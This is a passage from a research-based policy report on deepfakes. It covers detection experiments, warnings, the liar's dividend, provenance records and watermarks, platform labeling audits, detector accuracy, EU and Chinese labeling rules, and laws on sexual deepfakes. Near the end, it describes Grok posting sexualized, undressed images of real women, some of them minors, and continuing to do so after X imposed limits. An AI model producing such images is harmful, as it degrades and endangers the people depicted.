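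The improvement was small, considering that the website had already given participants every answer. At the second viewing, they still got almost a third of the videos wrong, and they reversed about a fifth of their correct judgments. Inattention may explain some of this, since the participants were paid online workers. They were also overconfident, rating their confidence at about 77% when they were right about 65% of the time.

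Exposure outside an experiment usually teaches less, because nobody tells people scrolling through a feed which clips were fake. Someone who mistakes a fake for a real video and never learns of the error may become more confident instead of more careful. Practice does not always help in experiments either. Groh and colleagues found in 2021 that participants did not get better at telling fake from real over ten trials.

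### General warnings

Companies and news organizations often warn the public that convincing fakes exist. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested such a warning in two online experiments in 2020 (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022).

For the first experiment, researchers hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the speech by swapping the face. Each of 1,396 Americans saw one of the two versions, with or without a warning above it that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

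The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73 points. The difference could be due to chance, but if the warning had helped people tell fake from real, it should have raised suspicion of the deepfake more than of the real video.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. Among those who received no warning, 24% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35% of those who received one. The warning also reduced the share who said, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

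Ternovski and colleagues caution that other ways of informing people might work better. The warning they tested gave no advice on how to judge a video and appeared immediately above the clip, whereas most people hear about deepfakes well before they see one. The effect may fade over time, or grow as people hear the message repeatedly.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found a different pattern in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They showed people a secretly filmed confession by a fictional official who had taken a bribe. A general warning did not measurably change whether people called the video a deepfake, but it made them less sure of the official's guilt. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average guilt rating fell from 2.14 to 0.73 for a deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for a real video. Both falls were statistically significant. The larger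 fall for the deepfake may be a sign of discernment, but each group had only about 40 people, and the difference between the two falls could be chance. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether.

*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged political deepfakes only slightly better than chance, even when researchers warned them or paid them for accuracy.

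### Short training with feedback

Teaching people what to look for works better. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained 524 people to recognize AI-generated faces. The researchers first inspected 500 fake faces from five generators and listed the visible mistakes, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merges with skin.

Each participant saw pictures from only one of the generators. Some received general training, with ten practice questions and a five-minute video about mistakes common to all five generators. Others received training for their own generator, with five practice questions and a video of one to three minutes. Participants saw an explanation after every practice answer. They took one test before the training and another with new pictures after it. The table gives their average accuracy when they judged one picture at a time.

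| Generator | General training, before and after | Specific training, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% to 68% | 58% to 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% to 72% | 65% to 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% to 77% | 70% to 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% to 81% | 89% to 97% |
| GPT-5's image generator (2025) | 75% to 76% | 82% to 94% |

General training made people worse at telling Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from real photographs. They already caught more than 90% of the fakes before training, and afterwards they mistook more real photographs for fakes. The general-training groups for StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 also made this mistake more often. Specific training caused no reliable increase in this mistake for any generator, so those groups got better at telling fakes from real photographs.

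Guo and colleagues had no untrained group that took both tests, so practice or an easier second test could explain part of the improvement. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable because both groups took the same tests. Specific training was clearly better for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, but its advantage for the three older generators could be due to chance.

Five months later, 342 of the participants returned and took the second test again without further training. Their accuracy had not reliably declined, and they did about as well on pictures they had never seen. People who found the training useful may have been more willing to return, but the result suggests that the benefits of a few minutes of good instruction can last for months.

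Training people to spot a specific generator's fakes has a practical drawback, because viewers rarely know which generator made a picture. Someone checking a suspicious profile photo, for example, can't choose the right training in advance.

The training also did not require public access to a generator. Teachers need labeled samples and a description of the generator's typical mistakes, and a developer could publish both while keeping the system private. If exposure helps mainly by supplying examples for such lessons, publishing samples could prepare viewers as well as limited access would, with fewer fakes in circulation.

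### When viewers know that a video is fake

If a platform labels a particular video as a deepfake, viewers don't have to detect the fake themselves, but they may still believe what the video shows. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Some participants read, just before watching a video, that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

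The second experiment used the official's confession. The third used a new video, in which a fictional vegan influencer admitted to eating meat. Clark and Lewandowsky counted the participants who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason:

| Video and warning | Bribe | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
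| Real, wrongly flagged as fake | 65.8% | 78.9% |

The warning clearly helped, but about half of the people who saw a flagged fake still relied on the fake. In the first experiment, even among people who accepted that the confession was fake, 54% used it to conclude that the official was guilty. When a noise covered the incriminating words, only 12% of viewers reached that conclusion from the video.

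The invented setting may have exaggerated the effect. Participants knew nothing about the official except what they learned in the experiment, and some may have treated his confession as part of the story, as they would in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

A larger experiment without a confession produced a similar result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain an account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most of them then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning reduced belief in his guilt, but warned viewers still suspected him more than people who never watched the video. Some remaining suspicion was reasonable, because the warning described the content only as "likely to be false".

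Spearing and colleagues also found that British participants trusted the witness more when she spoke with an Indian accent, and were less likely to think the video fake. The researchers had expected the accent to reduce trust. They suggest that people more easily notice flaws in a synthetic voice when its accent is familiar. If so, how well people detect fakes may depend on whose voice the forger imitates.

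Viewers' ability to recognize a fake is only part of a politician's defense, because corrections from journalists can also reduce the damage. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal harmed politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact checks reduced the harm.

### The liar's dividend in text and video

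Greater suspicion may also help politicians escape blame for things they really did. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then read a false claim, attributed to the politician, that the story was fake, while others read no response.

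Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, presented the scandals as either text or video. One version of the claims focused on the idea that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other combined blame for political opponents with a call for supporters to rally.

| False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | Support rose in both years | No reliable effect in either year |
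| Opponents are to blame | Support rose in both years | No reliable effect in 2021, a rise in 2022 |

For text, the gains in support for the politician ranged from 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations. In 2021, 44% of people who read about the scandal with no response from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a false claim in response. The only gain for video was 0.14 standard deviations.

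The liar's dividend appeared consistently for text but only once for video. Growing awareness could explain the later result, since the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the second experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and its participants came through a different recruitment company. Schiff and colleagues do not claim to know which of these differences mattered.

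Grohmann, Halle and Appel argue that the reassuring result for video came too early. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

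This shows that lying worked better than apologizing, which is a weaker finding than if lying had worked better than saying nothing. An apology could itself lower both ratings, because it confirms that the video is real and that the politician did something wrong. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Using unfamiliar politicians still improved on Schiff's experiments in one respect, because viewers in those experiments already knew some of the videos.

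People may doubt real videos even when no politician prompts them. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that participants often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. People who know about deepfakes can use that knowledge to dismiss real videos they dislike.

Neither the Schiff experiments nor the German one found that false claims of fakery reliably reduced general trust in the media. This counts against the fear that each such claim makes people doubt everything, although having people read a claim once in a survey is a poor test of how years of such claims would affect them.

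### Keeping up with new generators

Skill at spotting old fakes may not carry over to new ones, because different generators make different mistakes. Guo and colleagues found that the two sides of the glasses did not match in more than half of the StyleGAN2 faces with eyeglasses, but they found no such mismatch in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. Learning to inspect glasses would therefore not have helped anyone spot GPT-5's fakes. Most faces from these two newer generators instead looked unnaturally perfect, a flaw that did not appear in any picture from the three older generators.

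Newer fakes can be easier to spot. Before training, people judged Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces far more accurately than StyleGAN2 faces. But the comparison favors the older generator, because the real photographs came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, which StyleGAN's developers built to train their models. StyleGAN faces resemble those photographs in style, so the polished pictures from newer systems stand out. The researchers also used each generator's pictures without retouching, whereas a forger can keep only the most convincing ones.

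Researchers would have to train people on one generator and test them on a later one to find out whether the skill carries over. Guo and colleagues always tested people on a generator they had been trained on, including at the five-month follow-up. Both video collections that Hashmi and colleagues used date from 2021 or earlier, so their results don't measure how well people judge current fake videos.

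Few studies follow the same people while generators improve. The five-month follow-up by Guo and colleagues comes closest, but it used the same generators throughout. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a three-wave experiment in the United States and the Netherlands that lasted only a week and focused on the reputations of the politicians shown. Schiff and colleagues used the same design twice, 21 months apart, but with new participants the second time, and they measured support for politicians, not skill at detecting fakes.

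Average accuracy can stay flat from year to year because fakes and viewers have both improved or because neither has changed, so comparing it would not show whether people had learned. A useful panel study would show the same people both old and new fakes every year. Rising accuracy on old fakes they had not seen before would mean that they had learned something, and their accuracy on new fakes would show whether it still helped.

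A developer could test staged release itself by randomly choosing who gets early access or sees labeled samples, then measuring how well everyone in the study judges fakes just before general release.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

In most of these experiments, people judge a face or a clip with almost no context. Schiff and colleagues cropped news banners from their videos so that participants would not react to a particular outlet. Removing context makes an experiment better controlled, but it also removes information that careful viewers use. Outside an experiment, a viewer may know that an account has posted hoaxes before, or that a politician was abroad on the day of the supposed speech.

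Laboratory tasks also make people unusually alert to fakes, because they are asked whether a face is fake and often half of the examples are fake. People who saw the fake image of the Pope in a white coat among holiday photographs had no such prompt. Experiments may therefore underestimate how well people detect fakes when they know the source, and overestimate how well they do when they are not looking for fakes.

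The most important omission is the chance to check other sources, which is how officials and investigators exposed the fake Pentagon explosion. Participants in the experiments by Hashmi and by Guo could judge only from the video or picture in front of them. Guo and colleagues did include a task in which people saw a real and a fake face side by side and picked the real one. Accuracy was generally higher in that task, partly because choosing between two pictures is easier than judging one.

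An experiment closer to everyday life would let participants search for the event, look up the account and answer "I don't know yet". It could compare people who had used a generator, people who had taken a lesson in checking sources, and people who had done neither. Hit and false-alarm rates would still measure discernment, but they would cover the whole process of checking, not just what people can see.

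## Labels, provenance data and detectors in use

Someone who can't recognize a fake by sight may still be able to find out where it came from. Provenance data and watermarks record a picture's origin when software makes it. Detectors estimate its origin afterwards from the picture alone.

### A signed record, step by step

If a designer asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a person, OpenAI's software makes the picture and writes a short record of which system made it and when. It then calculates a hash, a number that depends on all the data in the picture, so changing a single pixel would give a different number. The software adds the hash to the record and signs the result with a private key, a secret number that only OpenAI holds. It attaches the signed record to the file, along with a certificate from another organization confirming that the key belongs to OpenAI.

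To check the file, a program calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It tests the signature with a public key from the certificate and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. If everything matches, nobody has changed the picture or the record since OpenAI signed them. If the designer later crops the picture in an editing program that supports the system, that program adds its own signed entry.

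Most companies that attach provenance records to media files follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and call the records Content Credentials. A critique of the standard, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), points out that a file's history doesn't prove that its content is true. For example, a camera can correctly record when it photographed a staged scene. A missing record is also weak evidence that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures have never had one.

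### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is part of the picture itself. As a generator makes an image, it changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that people usually need the watermark designer's own software to find. The pattern can remain when a website discards the attached record, but it holds much less information than the record does. Google's version is called SynthID. Some companies also use visible watermarks, such as the small ghost icon that Snapchat puts on its AI images, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026).

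Watermark checks can be wrong. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in October that politicians had shared five images that Google's checker identified as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the checker after the investigation.

A detector works without the cooperation of whoever made the file. Engineers train a program on many examples marked as real or synthetic until it scores the synthetic ones higher. Someone then sets a threshold, the score above which a file counts as fake, and faces the same trade-off between missed fakes and false alarms that viewers do.

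### From the generator to the viewer

On September 21, 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) and checked which marks each file carried. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and looked for labels a day later.

Some files are created without hidden marks. The two from Luma, for example, carried only a visible watermark. Developers of open-weight models also can't make everyone who downloads a model mark its output.

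OpenAI attached both a signed C2PA record and a SynthID watermark to the ChatGPT image. Instagram and X labeled the image, but TikTok did not, even though it lists C2PA records among the signals it uses.

Platforms can also lose provenance data when they process an upload. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) explains that platforms convert files to their own formats, and the new file may not keep the data. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original marks were gone. The marks that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools are built to detect had survived, which suggests that watermarks last longer than attached provenance data.

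Viewers may not see a post's label. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. In a larger sample of posts, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only there. Clark and Lewandowsky found that viewers who do see a label may still believe what a fake video shows.

If a viewer downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere, the next platform can use only the marks that remain. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently wrote its own labels into downloaded files.

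### A standard that was ready early

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Adobe announces the Content Authenticity Initiative with *The New York Times* and Twitter |
| February 2021 | Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others form C2PA |
| January 2022 | C2PA publishes the first version of its standard |
| March 2023 | Adobe launches its image generator Firefly, which attaches the records |
| October 2023 | Leica introduces a camera that signs its photographs |
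| February 2024 | OpenAI starts attaching the records to DALL·E images |
| May 2024 | TikTok announces that it will label uploads that carry the records |
| September 2025 | Google announces that its Pixel 10 phones sign their photographs |

Work on these defenses began before realistic image generators were available. Leibowicz (2025), in *Regulating Reality*, attributes a surge of activity around 2019 to the approaching 2020 US election. Platforms wrote policies on manipulated media, and companies began work on signed records.

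C2PA published its standard for provenance data three months before OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, but OpenAI didn't start using the standard until 22 months after that announcement.

Case studies from the Partnership on AI help explain the delay. The group launched a voluntary framework for synthetic media in February 2023 and required its supporters to report on how they applied it. *From Principles to Practices* (2024), by Leibowicz and Cardona, who both worked at the Partnership, draws lessons from 11 of the reports. TikTok and the dating app Bumble each wrote that they could identify synthetic content more easily if generation tools marked it. But the companies that make these tools have little reason to add marks until platforms read them, which platforms can't do until the marks exist. More time does not resolve this unless one side goes first or a government requires both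 to act.

In its case study, OpenAI raised a different concern, that policymakers and the public would trust provenance signals too much. This is a reason to explain the signals' limits before introducing them.

News organizations disagreed about when to use synthetic media. The BBC swapped the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous to protect their identities, and told viewers so in the narration and captions. Canada's CBC considered using AI to conceal a source but decided against it, partly because its audience was not yet familiar with the technology. That reason gives some support to the acclimatization rationale, since it implies that the CBC could have used the technique if the public had been better informed. But the organizations wrote these reports themselves, so the reports are better evidence of their reasoning than of how well their safeguards worked.

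### How often platforms label AI content

In 2024, Meta, LinkedIn and Google all promised to help people recognize AI-generated content. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested such promises in October 2025 by posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. It repeated the test in March 2026 with a smaller set. The table compares the results with those of the September experiment.

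| Test | Uploads | Share labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 33% overall |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 on the same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 61% overall: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

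In the first test, Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only content from its own tool. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved. Meta still did not seem to be attaching C2PA records to images from its AI website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% in six months is too large to take at face value, because the tests used different generators and the September one included only a single image from Meta's own tool. Small samples can also make a platform look worse. According to IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models in March. In September, however, it missed the one OpenAI video it received.

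All three tests were easy in one respect, because the testers wanted the platforms to find the marks, while people who want to deceive viewers can choose a generator that adds none. To see what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 at the end of August and closely examined 500 of them. They used the EU's definition of a deepfake, which covers realistic scenes of invented people and events as well as fakes of real people.

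Of the 400 posts the researchers found by searching for risky subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, 43 were deepfakes. Platforms showed an AI label on 14 of these, or 33%. The deepfakes in the whole sample that had a visible view count had a median of 160,000 views.

Even 33% may be too high. Five posts had a platform's AI label although the researchers could not confirm that they were synthetic, so the researchers probably also missed some convincing fakes that had no label. The sample is small, though, and covers only what the platforms recommended to new accounts.

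Wrong labels are a separate problem, especially for photographers whose genuine pictures are labeled as AI-generated. A study of platform policies, *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal a label. YouTube now lets creators remove labels added by its internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

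### Detectors on fakes in circulation

When a file has no label or provenance data, a platform or newsroom may turn to a detector. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The material came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, who suspected it was fake.

Open-source detectors that had scored almost perfectly on laboratory collections did little better than guessing on other material. The best video detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, down from 0.96 on its original test material.

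The best commercial detectors were right about 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio clips. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers partly relied on commercial detectors to decide which clips were fake. Almost all the images that the best image detector flagged were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. That may suit a platform that wants to avoid false accusations, but not a newsroom deciding whether to publish.

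Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, because members of their own team disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they checked twice. But analysts can agree and still be wrong. The analysts could also search for the original recording, while the detectors had only the file.

Later tests had similar results. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a simple open-source detector more carefully and raised its accuracy on the same image collection from 63% to 81%, close to the best commercial result. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents since 2018, including genuine items that people had called fake. The best academic or government detectors reached an AUC of about 0.75 for images and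 0.74 for videos. Paid tools generally did better, but most detectors did worse on videos than on images.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 36 tools detected fakes in a set of 100 difficult images. Commercial services generally did best, followed by general-purpose AI models that can examine pictures, then most open-source detectors. The ranking did not rely on accuracy because 79 of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored 79%.

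Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the detector that their own company, BitMind, sells. On material from 2024, it reached an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, slightly better than the best commercial detectors at the end of that year. But when they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. At that threshold, if one video in 100 were fake, it would flag about four genuine videos for every fake it caught.

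Detectors also go out of date. Newer versions of BitMind's detector raised the AUC from 0.864 to 0.936 on videos from generators that an older version had never seen. The *MNW benchmark* (2025), compiled by Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, contains more than 50,000 items. It includes as many generators as possible because most detectors still struggle with unfamiliar ones. *LITE* (2026) cites recent studies in which compression on social media also markedly reduced detectors' performance.

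As with training viewers, a developer could help without opening its system early, by giving detector makers samples of its output before the release.

### What European law required by December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers, the companies that offer generators, to mark the output so that machines can recognize it. Deployers, who use generators in their work, must visibly disclose deepfakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

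On June 10, 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with Article 50. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate on July 8 and 9, and the Commission issued its final guidelines on July 20. Article 50 applied from August 2, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. Those systems included most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026).

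The EU's code of practice on AI transparency asks providers to combine several methods, such as metadata and watermarks, because no single method is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough to satisfy the law. It also asks them to give the public a way to check content. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no widely accepted tests of these methods exist yet, so providers will at first have to test their own methods.

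Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their experiment ten weeks before the December deadline, so it is a useful guide to what was in place by then. They found machine-readable marks in 15 of the 17 files. Six of the ten tools attached C2PA records that the researchers could verify, and three of these (Google's Gemini and the tools from OpenAI and Runway) also used SynthID. The other tools may have had watermarks that only their makers could detect.

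The public had fewer ways to check those marks. In August, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of them. Providers have until February 2, 2027, to make watermark detection work across companies' systems, so on December 2 someone with a suspicious, unlabeled picture still had to guess which company's detector to try.

The law also doesn't require labels on deepfakes from before August 2. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the disclosure rule, and Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this could cover a large share of social media users. The rule also doesn't apply to platforms that only host other people's deepfakes, because they aren't deployers. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels as one possible measure.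 The Commission also recommends that labels stay on content when users share it within a platform, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026).

China gives platforms a more direct role under labeling measures that took effect on September 1, 2025, less than six months after the government published them. Providers must put a hidden mark in each file's metadata and add a visible label to many kinds of content. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden mark and label the posts that have it. If a post has no mark but the user declares AI content or the platform detects signs of it, the platform must label the post as possibly or suspected AI-generated.

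China's rule addresses the problem that TikTok and Bumble described by requiring generators to add marks and platforms to look for them. But none of these audits tested platforms inside China, so they can't show whether the rule works better.

### Previews, scandals and deadlines

The preview of DALL·E 2 did not lead to the use of signed provenance records, even though the standard was ready. Sora is a better example for defenders of staged release, since its videos had these records when the public got access in December 2024. But by then OpenAI had already been attaching them to images for ten months.

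Scandals don't explain the main steps well either. OpenAI announced the records for DALL·E in its plan for the 2024 elections, days before the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. This looks like preparation for a known date, as the work in 2019 did. But public criticism prompted Google to correct its SynthID checker, and Indicator's first audit may have encouraged platforms to improve before the second.

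The timing of the recent improvement in labeling fits legal deadlines better. Platforms labeled about a third of Indicator's posts ten months before Article 50 applied, and 61% of the researchers' uploads seven weeks after it did. YouTube introduced its internal detection system in May 2026, and a much higher share of the YouTube posts uploaded that summer had AI labels. This doesn't prove that the law caused the improvement, because the tests differed and the number of AI-generated posts may also have grown.

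| | AI images on Western platforms | AI images in China |
|---|---|---|
| Wide availability | August 2022 | August 2022 |
| First documented deception | By March 2023 | Not established |
| First written norm | Around 2019, in platform policies; January 2022 for signed records | January 2022, in draft rules |
| First routine check | Announced by TikTok in May 2024; incomplete in later audits | Required from September 2025 |
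| First binding rule | August 2026, in the EU | January 2023 |

In both columns, a written norm came before the starting date, so the lag is negative, but no staged release caused this. On Western platforms, a routine check came after 21 months and the EU's binding rule came after four years.

Auditors could test the effect of the law more directly by uploading the same files from accounts inside and outside the EU, before and after a deadline. A larger improvement inside the EU would suggest that the law had an effect. Equal improvement would be harder to interpret, because companies often use one system worldwide, and California and South Korea have similar rules.

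## How long laws took for sexual deepfakes and political advertising

Besides labeling laws, which cover synthetic media of every kind, lawmakers have written narrower laws against fake sexual images of real people and fakes of election candidates. Sexual deepfakes appeared before most people had heard of the technology, whereas experts predicted deepfakes of candidates for years before campaigns used many of them. If advance warning helps societies prepare, their defenses should be better against political deepfakes than against sexual ones.

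### The first bans and the first state laws

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" started posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces in place of the performers'. In January 2018 another user released FakeApp, a free program that let people make such videos without writing code. No company controlled the method, so nobody staged its release. Reddit banned the videos in February, and Twitter and Pornhub announced similar bans. Users moved to sites without such rules, including MrDeepfakes, which opened that year and became the largest of them.

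The company now called Sensity counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classified 96% of them as pornographic. Virginia's legislature was among the first to respond. In July 2019 it extended the state's law against sharing intimate pictures without consent to cover fake ones, much as newsrooms had extended old rules to cover Photoshop. This came about 18 months after FakeApp, which is quick for a legislature. California followed in October with a law that let victims sue.

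The 2015 "revenge porn" law in England and Wales excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them, so it did not cover a woman's face pasted onto a naked body. The Online Safety Act 2023 made sharing such images an offense from January 2024, six years after FakeApp was released.

### What moved Congress

Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes from 2018 onward, but for years none of them made sexual deepfakes a federal crime. In autumn 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make nude pictures of their classmates. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post had about 47 million views before the company removed it.

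Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the Take It Down Act later that year, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Melania Trump campaigned for it, as did Elliston Berry, one of the Texas pupils, and Francesca Mani, one of those in New Jersey. The House passed it 409 to 2. It was signed on May 19, 2025 (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*), more than seven years after FakeApp appeared but less than a year after Cruz introduced the bill.

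Campaigning by victims and the Swift scandal explain the timing better than exposure alone, since sexual deepfakes had been circulating for six years before the bill existed. The two came too close together to separate their effects. The delay could arguably be measured from 2022, when open image generators extended the abuse from celebrities to almost anyone, in which case Congress took less than three years.

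The link between a scandal and a new law is clearer in South Korea. In late August 2024, Korean media exposed large Telegram groups that were trading sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and soldiers. About a month later, the National Assembly voted to make even possessing or watching such material a crime. It had already outlawed making and distributing sexual deepfakes in 2020, so the 2024 vote strengthened an existing law.

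### Forty-eight hours

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. This applied from the day the act was signed. The act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a request from the person in it, but Congress gave them a year to set up a process for handling these requests.

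According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid removal request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details. The rule probably covers social media, messaging, image-sharing and gaming services. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, but Orrick says it is still unclear what this involves.

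This is a remedy, in the terms Bernardi and colleagues use, so it starts only after the picture has been posted. A woman has to learn that the picture exists, find it and file a request with each platform, while anyone who saved a copy can alter it slightly and post it again. Civil liberties groups worry that platforms will remove too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline will take down lawful material because they have no time to check the complaint.

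Since December 2021 a British charity has run StopNCII, a voluntary system that lets adults turn an intimate picture into a digital fingerprint on their own device, so they never have to send anyone the picture. Facebook, Instagram and other participating services compare uploads with the fingerprints. The method can't recognize a new fake, because it only catches copies of images that somebody has already reported.

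The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule in May 2026. *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (FTC, 2026) introduced a website where people can report platforms that ignore a valid removal request or have no way to make one. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to the same announcement.

The FTC also wrote to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. It told them that they appeared to be breaking the law because they offered victims no way to request removal. The act regulates the publishing and removal of images, not the software that makes them. The FTC does not appear to have sued or fined anyone under the removal rule by early December 2026. Six months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of lawsuits and fines is weak evidence of how firmly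 the agency will act.

Some officials used existing laws rather than wait for a special one. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites under a law against unfair business practices. The sites had drawn 200 million visits in six months.

### Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X (formerly Twitter). In late 2025, users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok publicly post a version with her clothes removed. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* notes that some of the people pictured were minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok images that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualized pictures in 11 days.

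X at first put the responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. Stability AI had taken much the same position on Stable Diffusion in 2022. On January 9 X limited image generation in its replies to paying subscribers. Five days later it said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still produced sexualized pictures in response to 45 of their first 55 prompts.

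Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, moved almost as fast. It contacted X on January 5 and gave the company until January 9 to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on January 12. Since March 2025 the Online Safety Act had required platforms to protect users from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

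After that the case slowed down:

| Date in 2026 | Step in Ofcom's investigation |
|---|---|
| February 3 | Ofcom finds that it has no jurisdiction over xAI |
| February and March | Its staff test X and Grok from their own accounts |
| October 14 | Ofcom narrows the case to illegal content |
| Early December | No provisional findings published |

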